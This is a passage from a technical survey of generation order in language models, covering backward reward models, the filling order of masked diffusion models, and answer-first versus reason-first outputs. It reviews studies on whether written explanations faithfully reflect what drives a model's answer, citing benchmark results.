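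The paper illustrates this assumption with a problem about Carla, who is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. QwenMath's top solution wrongly resumed the download where it had stopped, added a second restart and got 140. Reverse Reward preferred a correct solution that mentions downloading the whole file again, which makes the phrase "from the beginning" in the question easier to predict.

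The backward model scores a solution by how easily it can predict the question from that solution, so a wrong solution can still score highly. For example, a solution that only copied out the question would make the question very easy to predict. A high score also doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer. The backward model processes only the finished text, so it gives a solution the same score whether the forward model used the steps to reach the answer or had already determined the answer and generated steps to match.

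## What happens when a model can fill in text in any order?

A model that can fill in text in any order still works mostly from left to right, at least on mathematics and code. But it can also write a conclusion before the reasoning that appears above it, or work out the reasoning first and then complete an answer at the top. A reader can't tell from the finished text which came first.

### From shuffled orders to blanks

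Backward and permuted-order models each learn one fixed order, whereas Yang and colleagues (2019) trained XLNet on many randomly drawn orders. They used it mainly for tasks such as question answering and classification, not for generating text.

Masked diffusion models have nearly the same training goal. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) gives the equation that connects the two methods. With suitable weights, the loss on the blanks equals

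average over all orders σ of −Σ log p(x_σ(l) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(l−1))

where σ(l) is the position that comes l-th in the order σ. Take "It had rained" as three tokens. Across the six possible orders, a model has to predict "had" from nothing, from "It", from "rained", or from both. A masked model practises the same four predictions when it fills in blanks. This variety also helps to weaken the reversal curse.

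*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that left to right is just one of the orders learned by a model that can fill in text in any order. The model gets very little direct practice at that order. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) derives how often training shows a model exactly the beginning of a text and hides the rest. By its formula, the chance of seeing only the first five tokens of a ten-token text is 1 in 2,772, because there is a 1 in 11 chance that five tokens are visible and there are 252 ways to choose which five. The chance of seeing only the first 512 tokens of a 1,024-token text is about 10⁻³¹⁰.

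Two of the best-known open models of this kind are LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch by filling in blanks. Dream has 7 billion, and its training started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

### Filling in a short sum

Suppose a prompt asks for 3 × 4 + 5, with the answer before the working, and the response has five blanks. In each round, the model predicts every blank, keeps the prediction it gives the highest probability, and discards the others. The probabilities here are invented:

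| Round | Blank 1 | Blank 2 | Blank 3 | Blank 4 | Blank 5 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 (0.35) | because (0.90) | 12 (0.70) | + (0.85) | 5 (0.80) | because |
| 2 | 27 (0.35) | – | 12 (0.75) | + (0.95) | 5 (0.85) | + |
| 3 | 17 (0.40) | – | 12 (0.80) | – | 5 (0.95) | 5 |
| 4 | 17 (0.50) | – | 12 (0.90) | – | – | 12 |
| 5 | 17 (0.98) | – | – | – | – | 17 |

The finished text is "17 because 12 + 5". The model filled in the answer, 17, last, even though it comes first in the text. If the model had worked strictly from left to right, it would have kept 27 in the first round, which is what you get by adding before multiplying.

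This method is called confidence-based selection. Under other rules, the model picks the blank where its best guess has the largest lead over the second-best, or where the entropy is lowest. Filling several blanks per round is faster but usually less accurate, because the model chooses each token without conditioning on the others chosen in that round.

Most systems divide the response into blocks and complete each block before starting the next. Larger blocks give the model more freedom over the order. A model with a block size of 1 has to write from left to right, while one with a block as long as the response can start anywhere. Researchers can impose blocks on a model such as LLaDA after training, and they have trained newer models, called block diffusion models, to work this way from the start.

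### Which orders do models follow?

Hou and Kwok recorded the order in which LLaDA and SDAR, a block diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, wrote code for HumanEval. Both worked in blocks of 32 tokens and filled one blank per step. In a strict left-to-right order, the tenth step would fill the tenth position. SDAR filled the exact position this order predicts at 39% of steps, and LLaDA did at 27%. SDAR was within two positions of it at 75% of steps, and LLaDA at 70%. A random order within each block would give an exact match at about 3% of steps and be within two positions at about 15%.

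*Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model filled the leftmost remaining blank. Dream did so at 92% of steps and LLaDA at 73%. This measure is less strict than requiring each position to match its step number. If a model fills position 5 and then positions 1 to 4 in order, it fills the leftmost blank in four steps out of five, but no position matches its step number. LLaDA was also restricted to blocks in this test, so the procedure imposed part of its order.

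The order in which a model fills in text depends on the task. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) analysed a 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA on 58 benchmarks. They measured how closely it followed page order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of tokens is filled in page order and 0 if half the pairs are reversed. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, so about 90% of pairs were filled in page order, ignoring ties. It was lower for language understanding and agent tasks. In the last block it fell for every kind of task, because the model tended to place the end-of-text marker and then fill in the text before it. On Sudoku puzzles, models tended to fill the easier cells first.

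### Task, training text or selection rule?

The selection rule could produce much of the left-to-right pattern. According to *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025), a model's confidence generally falls from left to right, so it is usually most confident about the leftmost blank and, once that is filled, about the next one along. This is likely because the prompt is on the left, which gives the model the most context for the first blank. One could test this by also giving the model the end of the text. If proximity to known text explains the pattern, the model should then work inwards from both ends.

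Li and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training text. They split texts into segments and measured how much the earlier segments help a language model predict the next one, beyond what the prompt provides. The improvement was large for both web pages and long mathematical solutions. But this doesn't show that the dependence runs from left to right, because by the chain rule, a perfect predictor would get the same average improvement if it read the segments in reverse order.

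Their training experiment is better evidence. After further training on long chains of thought, LLaDA filled the leftmost blank at 81% of steps, up from 73%. Dream's rate rose only from 92% to 93%, but it had little room to rise.

The task must also matter, since Zhong and colleagues found that the same model used different orders on different tasks. So all three explanations seem partly right. Dream's autoregressive starting weights probably contribute too, but they can't explain why LLaDA, which didn't start from such weights, also goes mostly from left to right.

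A model's habits don't settle which order works best. Hou and Kwok compared strict left-to-right filling with three common selection rules on the 164 HumanEval problems. The table gives the percentage solved, with the best of the three rules in the free-order column:

| Model | Trained in blocks? | Free order | Left to right | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1-Mini | Yes | 79.3 | 87.8 | +14 |
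| Fast-dLLM v2 | Yes | 65.9 | 72.0 | +10 |
| SDAR | Yes | 77.4 | 79.3 | +3 |
| Dream | No | 51.8 | 52.4 | +1 |
| LLaDA | No | 45.7 | 41.5 | −7 |

SDAR's advantage of 1.9 points amounts to only three problems, and Dream's to one, so neither is strong evidence alone. The pattern across models is more convincing. Left-to-right order also had the best average over six benchmarks for all three block diffusion models, although the differences on mathematics were often tiny. Hou and Kwok point out that block training exposes a model to left-to-right contexts far more often, because everything before the current block is always visible. SDAR and Fast-dLLM v2 also started from autoregressive models.

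One SDAR failure shows how free order can go wrong. The task was to write a function that counts letters and returns an empty result for empty input. A correct solution began by checking for empty input with "if". The model gave "if" a probability of 0.20 in the first open position, but gave "=" 0.28 in the next. The confidence rule kept "=", which forced the line to be an assignment and left no room for the check, so the finished program crashed on empty input.

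### Does free order find fewer solutions?

A single attempt may not show how many different solutions a model can find. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. These are LLaDA's results in per cent, with blocks of 32 tokens. MBPP is another set of short programming tasks.

| Order | Attempts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
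|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 1 | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Random | 1 | 43.3 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Most confident first | 128 | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Left to right | 128 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| Random | 128 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 64.9 |

Free order scores higher than left to right on all four tests with one attempt, but lower on all four with 128. With 1,024 attempts on HumanEval, left to right solved 35 problems (21.3% of the total) that free order never solved, while free order solved only one (0.6%) that left to right never solved. Results on HumanEval also got steadily worse as the block size grew.

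Repeated attempts matter for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes finds. When Ni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaDA in left-to-right order, its GSM8K score rose from 78.6% to 89.1%. Training in a fixed random order raised it to only 82.2%.

Ni and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the tokens that free order postpones. These are often connecting words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since", which can send an argument in different directions. After "The street was wet", for example, a left-to-right model has to choose between words like "because" and "so", each of which leads to a different continuation. If the model fills in "it had rained" first, "because" becomes almost the only word that fits the gap. They measured much lower entropy at such connecting words when LLaDA generated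 text in free order, and concluded that free order had limited the model's exploration of different continuations.

Low entropy at the connecting word isn't enough to show this. Suppose the only options are "because it had rained" and "so we wore boots", and they are equally likely. A model writing from left to right has 0.69 nats of uncertainty at the connecting word and none afterwards. If it fills in the clause first, it has 0.69 nats there and none at the connecting word. In both cases it writes each sentence half the time. The order changes where the uncertainty occurs but not the total, as the chain rule requires. Consistent with this, Ni and colleagues found that entropy averaged over all tokens was about the same in the two orders.

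### Postponing or filtering?

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, trace most of the lost variety to a detail of the selection rule. Researchers use the term "confidence-based" for two procedures:

- **Draw, then choose.** The model draws a random token for every blank, in proportion to its probabilities, and keeps the drawn token that has the highest probability.
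- **Choose, then draw.** The model finds the blank where its best guess has the highest probability, then draws a token for that blank and keeps it whatever it is.

The two methods give the same result if the model always takes its best guess, as in the short sum above, but they differ if it draws tokens at random to get varied answers. Suppose there are ten blanks, each with a 60% chance of drawing its most likely token. If the model chooses a blank first and then draws its token, it keeps a less likely token 40% of the time. If it draws a token for every blank first and then keeps the most probable one, it keeps a less likely token only when all ten blanks draw one, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds (0.4¹⁰).

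Ni and colleagues used the draw-first rule. Jeon and colleagues measured its effect in LLaDA, with a sampling setting that made unlikely tokens more common. Only about 1% of the tokens LLaDA kept were not its first choice, compared with over 36% when it chose the blank first. The rule discards most of the unusual tokens, which may explain why Ni and colleagues couldn't close the gap by making the draws more random.

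When Jeon and colleagues had LLaDA choose which blank to fill before choosing the token, it solved about as many problems over repeated attempts as it did from left to right. This rule still puts off uncertain tokens, so postponing them can't be the main cause of the loss. They then had the model start with its most uncertain blank and continue as before. Within 64 attempts, the model solved 69.7% of the HumanEval problems it had missed on a single attempt, compared with 54.5% from left to right. So the trap that Ni and colleagues found is real for the rule they tested, but free order can avoid it.

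### Asking for the answer first

Generating text in any order has a clearer advantage when the answer has to appear before the reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive model, asking each for either the reasoning or the answer first. When the answer came first, Qwen lost about 67% of its accuracy on GSM8K and Dream lost about 46%, while LLaDA lost only a few per cent.

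They also built a test called ReasonOrderQA, in which a model has to find three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and combine them with a formula. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model and filling order | Reason first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15% |
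| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4 | 54.5 | 10% |

Qwen is far better than LLaDA when it can reason before answering, so the result is a reason to use LLaDA only if the answer must come before the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to the time at which it fills in the answer. Hard answers have low confidence, so the rule leaves them until later. They recorded the step, out of 256, at which the whole answer was in place:

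| Formula | Left to right | Most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

The delay probably helps, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. LLaDA scored 10 points lower when the researchers forced it to work from left to right, which made it fix the answer early. It still scored 18 points higher than Qwen. The two models differ in their training and design. LLaDA also predicts every later position before it fixes the answer, so it may do some of the calculation there.

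A late answer isn't necessarily correct either. For (X + Y) × Z, LLaDA filled in correct answers after about 30 steps on average, compared with 63 for all answers, so the wrong ones must have come later on average. For the hardest formula, LLaDA took about 200 steps to fill in the answer and got one problem right out of 109. Low confidence can mean that the model needs more of the working first, or that it can't do the problem.

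The method also fails when the answer looks about as easy as the steps that lead to it. For X + Y − Z, LLaDA usually fixed the answer within 13 steps, and its accuracy stayed at about 55% from step 20 onwards. Increasing the number of blanks from 64 to 256 lowered the final accuracy, and LLaDA's predictions took 20 to 87 steps to contain nearly all the hidden numbers, up from 4 to 11.

### How both results can be right

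*The Flexibility Trap* and *Thinking Out of Order* seem to disagree about free order because they measured different things. *Thinking Out of Order* found free order ahead when the model gave one response per problem and always kept its best guess. *The Flexibility Trap* also found it ahead with one attempt. Free order fell behind only over many attempts, mostly because of the draw-first rule, which makes no difference when a model always keeps its best guess.

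The layout also differed. An ordinary solution puts the reasoning before the answer, so a left-to-right model can use the reasoning when it writes the answer. If the answer comes first, the model has to write it before any of the reasoning.

Block size also affects how much reasoning LLaDA can fill in before it commits to an answer at the top. Yu and colleagues used a single block of 256 tokens, so LLaDA could fill in the entire explanation before the answer. With the 32-token blocks that Ni and colleagues used, it would have to complete the answer and the rest of the first 32 tokens before filling in the remaining reasoning. The freedom to fill in tokens in any order thus protects answer-first responses, but it also reduced the variety of solutions in Ni and colleagues' study.

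### When does the answer settle?

A model that can fill in text in any order can also fix the answer at the bottom of the page before the reasoning above it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) calls a response answer-first if the model fixes the answer before filling in half of the reasoning that precedes it on the page. On GSM8K, with no restriction on order, telling models to reason explicitly made answer-first responses more common. On harder mathematics problems with little space for the response, two LLaDA models filled in most of the reasoning after the answer, while Dream usually fixed its answer after the reasoning.

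The same study then reserved a one-token slot for the answer in multiple-choice questions. All three models filled it very early. Delaying the slot improved accuracy more than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount. This is stronger evidence than the recorded steps in *Thinking Out of Order* that timing matters, because the researchers kept the question the same and changed when the answer became available.

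A model may also favour an answer well before it fixes one. Since it predicts every blank in each round, researchers can read its current best guess for the answer at any point. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, did this with LLaDA on GSM8K. The table shows how often the right answer had already been its best guess:

| Filling order | After a quarter of the steps | After half the steps |
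|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, with "Answer:" already in place | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's title overstates the result in the first row, because with the usual rule, the right answer had not yet appeared as the best guess by the halfway point in about three quarters of cases. The figures also include only responses that ended up correct, so they leave out early guesses that were wrong and stayed wrong. They record the first time the right answer appeared, even if the guess later changed. However, the researchers found that answer tokens generally changed less than other tokens.

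The high figures for random order don't mean that the model skipped the reasoning. Halfway through a random order, half the tokens from every part of the solution are visible, possibly including the last line of working. In the confidence-based runs, the model worked in blocks of 32 tokens, so at the same point it had completed only the first half of the response. The right number appears much sooner when "Answer:" is written in advance, which fixes where the answer will go but adds no information about the problem.

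### What a log of the filling order can show

An ordinary autoregressive model writes tokens in the order they appear on the page, so the text itself records that order. A masked diffusion model can fill in blanks in any order, so we need a log of which blank it filled at each step. We can use the log to rule out some text as a cause of the model's answer. If the model fixed its answer at step 10 and never revised it, a sentence it filled in at step 200 can't have contributed to that answer.

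The log can't show that an earlier token contributed to a later one. In the short sum, the model filled in "because" before "17", but the answer doesn't depend on that word. Even "12" might have made no difference. The model's best guess for the answer had already changed to 17 in the third round, before "12" was in place, so it could have worked out the total without "12" and only become more confident later.

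To find out, we could stop the run after the fourth round, replace "12" with "13", and let the model fill in the last blank. If it writes 18, the answer depends on the number in the working. If it still writes 17, that number probably had little effect on the answer, even though the model filled it in first.

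## Does writing the reason before the answer make the reason count?

A reason written before the answer can influence it, but may not. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did. Neither order has done better overall in experiments on ordinary left-to-right models. In one large comparison, explanations written afterwards described the influences on the answer more accurately, and in several others, models answered less accurately when they had to explain first.

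### What each order allows

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two formats as formulas. In simplified notation, Q is the question, R the written reason and A the answer:

| | Answer-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|
| Written first | A, from P(A given Q) | R, from P(R given Q) |
| Written second | R, from P(R given Q and A) | A, from P(A given Q and R) |
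| Possible influences | Q → A, Q → R, A → R | Q → R, Q → A, R → A |

Only the arrow between reason and answer changes direction. Replacing the reason in an answer-first response doesn't change the answer, because the model has already written the answer. In intervention notation, P(A | Q, do(R)) = P(A | Q).

A reason written before the answer may have no effect on it. We can test this by changing what the model has written, as we did with the short sum in the previous section. Suppose a prompt says that it rained all night and asks whether the street is wet. The model writes "Rain wets streets" and then answers "yes". If replacing that reason with "A roof covers the street" makes "yes" much less probable, the written reason affects the answer. If the probability doesn't change, the model is answering from the question alone.

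The reason and the answer can also agree because they have a common source, if the model settles on an answer while it processes the question and then writes a reason that suits it. The order of writing therefore determines which influences are possible, but not which ones occurred. (For masked diffusion models, the order on the page doesn't settle even that.)

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, which is possible only if the model writes the explanation first. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, which is possible in either order. Someone who recognises a friend across the street and then says "It was the hat" may be right, even though saying so played no part in the recognition.

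Both formats date from 2018, when Camburu and colleagues published *e-SNLI*, a collection of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. They called the formats "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict". The second later became known as chain of thought.

### Testing an explanation by changing the question

Most comparisons of how accurately models explain themselves use a counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers insert a word into the question and run the model again. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.

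Siegel and colleagues give two examples in which Qwen2.5-72B had to say whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one, the first text described a teacher warning her students to be quiet in a museum, and the second said that she wanted the class to enjoy the trip. When the researchers added "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model's answer changed from neutral to contradiction. The explanation mentioned the added word, so it passes the test.

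In the other example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the question is whether the man is outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" changed the model's answer from neutral (99.8%) to yes (93.8%). Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation fails because it didn't mention the colour.

A model could pass every time by repeating the whole question. A later version of the test therefore correlates two measurements across many changed questions. One is whether the explanation mentions the change. The other is how far the change moved the answer probabilities, measured by the total variation distance:

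½ Σ |p(answer) before − p(answer) after|

This is 0 if no probability moves and 1 if all of it moves to other answers. For "greyish" it is 0.94. An explanation that mentions everything gains nothing from this version, because what it mentions doesn't depend on the effect.

However, the correlation favours short explanations. Siegel and colleagues show this for a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed, and which gives nearly the same results. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

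| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Other words mentioned (of 980) | 49 | 392 |
| Correlation | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The long explanations mention twice as many of the influential words but score about half as high, because they also mention many words that made no difference. To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations at five levels of detail and measured how well the mentions separated influential words from the others across all five.

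The researchers tested 75 models with the explanation before the answer and with it after, using 20,000 changed questions from each of three datasets. Larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. The main conclusions concern model size, accuracy and the length of explanations, not the order.

Sun reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that applies to all these tests. The tests compare one output of the model with another, so they may measure only whether the model is consistent with itself. A model might mention "exultantly" because it is an odd word, without any connection to the computation that changed the answer.

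### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the correlation test to eight models that answer questions about pictures. An image editor removed one object from each picture, such as the ducks from a scene with the caption "Children running near ducks". The researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved, and another language model judged whether the explanations mentioned the object. These are the average correlations:

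| Task | Picture pairs | Answer-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need everyday knowledge (A-OKVQA) | 2,841 | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Whether a caption fits a picture (SNLI-VE) | 2,466 | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Answer-first explanations scored higher for every model on both tasks. But all the correlations were modest, so neither order reliably shows what influenced the answer.

The prompts differed in wording as well as order. The answer-first prompt asked the model why it had given its answer, and the reason-first prompt told it to think step by step. But a plainer reason-first prompt gave similar results. The gap was also nearly as large (0.110 compared with 0.119) when the researchers included only cases where both orders gave the same answer to the original picture.

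A control experiment suggests another explanation for part of the gap. The researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything, and tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the results. The table shows how often its answer changed:

| Change to the picture | Answer-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn, nothing removed | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Object removed | 9.4% | 13.8% |

Removing the object added 5.8 points in both orders, so the object seems to have mattered equally in each. The reason-first answers were less stable, probably because a slightly different picture leads the model to write a different reason, which then pushes it towards a different answer. When an answer changes this way, we shouldn't expect the explanation to mention the missing object, yet each such case lowers the correlation.

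If this is right, reason-first explanations score lower partly because they do influence the answer. Researchers could test this by sampling many reasons for each picture and averaging the answer probabilities, which would remove most of this instability. They should also compare explanations of equal length, since step-by-step reasoning may mention more objects.

### Predicting what the model will do next

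Another measure strongly favours reasons written first. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The predictor was GPT-5-mini, which made 1,204 predictions for each of three models, with and without the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

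| Model | Explanation after the answer | Step-by-step reasoning before it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

Much of this advantage comes from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain it gave for predictions about Llama itself. In one published example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage mentions no such office, which nearly gives away the answer.

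The remaining quarter may reflect something particular to Llama. But even perfect prediction wouldn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer, because a good description of a model's habits would also help predict its answers.

### Changing only the order

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions the same but swapped two output fields, so that the model wrote either the answer or the reason first. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, and measured how often each gave the same answer in both orders.

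High agreement between the two orders doesn't show that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, although some researchers treat it as a sign that they do. A model that ignores its written reasons would give the same answer in both orders every time. In one task, LLaVA had to choose which of two images matched a caption. It gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first image and the second was correct.

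Disagreement is more informative, since it suggests that writing the reason first changed the answer. That change need not be an improvement. The table shows Qwen-VL's accuracy on the same image-choosing task:

| Correct image | Reason-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Qwen-VL chose the first image much more often when it explained before answering, but its overall accuracy barely changed. Some of the differences on these tests may also come from formatting, because reason-first responses more often failed to give the answer in the required form.

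An explanation written after the answer may also fail to match it. Asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, a fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic" but then explained that the vehicles were passenger shuttles.

### Quoting the evidence first

Reason-first output can also lower accuracy when the reason is only a quotation. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify documents and quote the passages that supported their answers. Because people had already marked the relevant passages, the researchers could check the quotations. They used 300 examples from each of five datasets:

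| Task | GPT-4, answer first | GPT-4, quotation first | Gemini, answer first | Gemini, quotation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Medical trial results | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Health questions | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

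GPT-4 did better with the answer first on four of the five tasks. Elbakian and Carton report significant differences for GPT-4 on reading comprehension, scientific claims and health questions, and none for Gemini. GPT-4 did better with the quotation first only on medical trials, and that result is doubtful because it failed to produce a valid quotation for 40% of the trials, and the published counts imply that its accuracy of 88.8% excludes those cases.

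GPT-4's answers did depend on the evidence. On scientific claims, it scored 84.3% without quoting anything, 94.7% when the researchers gave it the passages humans had marked as evidence, and 63.3% when they deleted those passages from the document. But making GPT-4 find and quote the evidence first did not help much, and a poor quotation might even mislead it.

These tasks require little calculation, but in maths problems the written steps hold intermediate results that later steps need. That would explain why, in the earlier comparison with diffusion models, Qwen2.5-7B did so much worse on maths problems when it had to answer first.

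### Reasons written by someone who knew the diagnosis

The clearest case of harm comes from training. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a person's health record whether they would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 people, 8,802 of whom were later diagnosed. A language model wrote an explanation for each training example after seeing the record and the correct outcome.

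The researchers scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who was later diagnosed above a random person who wasn't; guessing gives 0.5. Across 504 combinations of settings, models trained to give only the prediction averaged 0.734, compared with 0.604 for those trained to write a free-form explanation first and 0.592 for those trained to write a step-by-step explanation first.

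The team then put the prediction before the same free-form explanations:

| Model | Prediction only | Explanation first | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Training with the prediction first recovered all the performance lost when the explanation came first. The text was the same in both orders, so its content can't be harmful in itself. The prediction was an equally small share of the text in both, so the length of the explanations alone can't account for the loss. A clinical expert had also rated a sample of the explanations highly.

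Su and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model reads the record, then an explanation whose author knew the outcome, and then predicts the outcome. One such explanation for a future patient ends with the statement that the record supports progression to a diagnosis within five years. The model can predict the outcome from that sentence without using the record. Its loss on the outcome is then close to zero, so training does little to strengthen the link from record to outcome.

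When the model is in use, the outcome is unknown. If the explanation comes first, the model has to write its own, which may support the wrong outcome. It then relies on that explanation as heavily as it learned to rely on training explanations written with knowledge of the outcome. If the prediction comes first, the model predicts from the record alone in both training and use. It then writes an explanation to fit a label it already has, as the original author did.

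Even a perfect model could lose performance this way. Suppose half the people have a 10% risk of being diagnosed and half have a 50% risk. A perfect prediction-first model outputs these risks and has a ROC-AUC of 0.74. A perfect explanation-first model writes an explanation that fits a future patient for a random 10% of the first group and a random 50% of the second. It then outputs a risk close to 0 or 1, because the explanation already implies the outcome. It still predicts the right number of diagnoses in each group, as the chain rule requires, but its ROC-AUC falls to 0.60. The numbers in this example are invented, and their resemblance to the measured averages is a coincidence, but the example shows that a large drop is possible without any mistake in learning.

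The real models also made mistakes that look like imitation of the explanations. Su and colleagues compared the best prediction-only model with the best model that wrote a free-form explanation first. Of the 119 people whom only the prediction-only model classified correctly, 42 were later diagnosed with dementia. The other model predicted no dementia for them, despite risk factors such as diabetes and depression, because their records contained no dementia code. No record in the task could contain one, since the records stopped at least a year before the first diagnosis.

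The experiments don't test explanations written from the record alone in the same explanation-first format, which would be an important control. If the harm comes from the explanation's author knowing the outcome, these explanations should cause less of it. The detailed experiments cover only dementia, though a single comparison on heart disease and stroke pointed the same way, with 0.669 for prediction only and 0.632 for explanation first.

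Liang and colleagues provide a partial replication with pictures. They had Qwen-VL write 100,000 explanations from the correct labels and checked that a model could recover the label from each one. This check would favour explanations that give the answer away. They then trained both models on the explanations in both orders. The table gives F1 scores, which reward finding the cases of each type without raising false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100:

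| Model and correct label | Reason-first, before | Answer-first, before | Reason-first, after | Answer-first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, caption follows | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-VL, neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen-VL, contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA, caption follows | 63.3 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA, neutral | 14.2 | 11.4 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
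| LLaVA, contradiction | 62.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 86.4 |

Before training, answer-first and reason-first output each scored higher in three of the six rows. After training, answer-first scored higher in all six, as Su and colleagues' account would predict. But training improved the scores in both orders, so here the informed explanations limited the gain from reason-first output rather than causing a loss.

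### Derivations written after the conclusion

Ordinary training text may contain a milder form of the same problem. People often work at least partly backward from a conclusion, then write a justification that runs from premises to conclusion. A mathematician may guess a result, try several approaches and publish only the proof that worked. A columnist may start with an opinion and then look for arguments to support it.

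A language model trained on such text can learn what a derivation looks like without seeing a record of an actual derivation. The author knew the conclusion when choosing the early sentences, so they may already give it away. A model that learns to write similar sentences may commit to a conclusion before writing anything that justifies it. This is an inference from the fine-tuning experiments, and none of the studies above tests it on ordinary training text.

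Some of their results do fit the idea. Liang and colleagues found that both their models answered almost perfectly when given the human-written justifications in A-OKVQA, so those justifications largely reveal the answer. Siegel and colleagues found that models without instruction training wrote explanations about as long as the human-written examples in the prompt, which suggests the models were imitating the form. Siegel and colleagues also point out that such imitation can produce faithful explanations by luck, if the most natural way to explain an answer matches the way the model found it.

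A justification written after the answer can still be valid, and a model can learn valid steps from it. The steps in a proof are just as usable if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. To test whether it matters that the writer already knew the answer, researchers could train two matched models on solutions to the same problems. One model would learn from work recorded as people solved each problem, including the false starts, and the other from solutions by people who had been given the answer. Researchers could then alter a step in each model's own reasoning and see which model's answers changed more.

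## Can a model settle on an answer before it writes the reasons?

A model can settle on an answer before it writes the reasons, particularly on easy questions. Researchers have predicted some models' final answers from their internal states before the models had written any reasoning. On problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps, it usually reaches the answer during the reasoning, but models often keep writing long after the answer has stopped changing.

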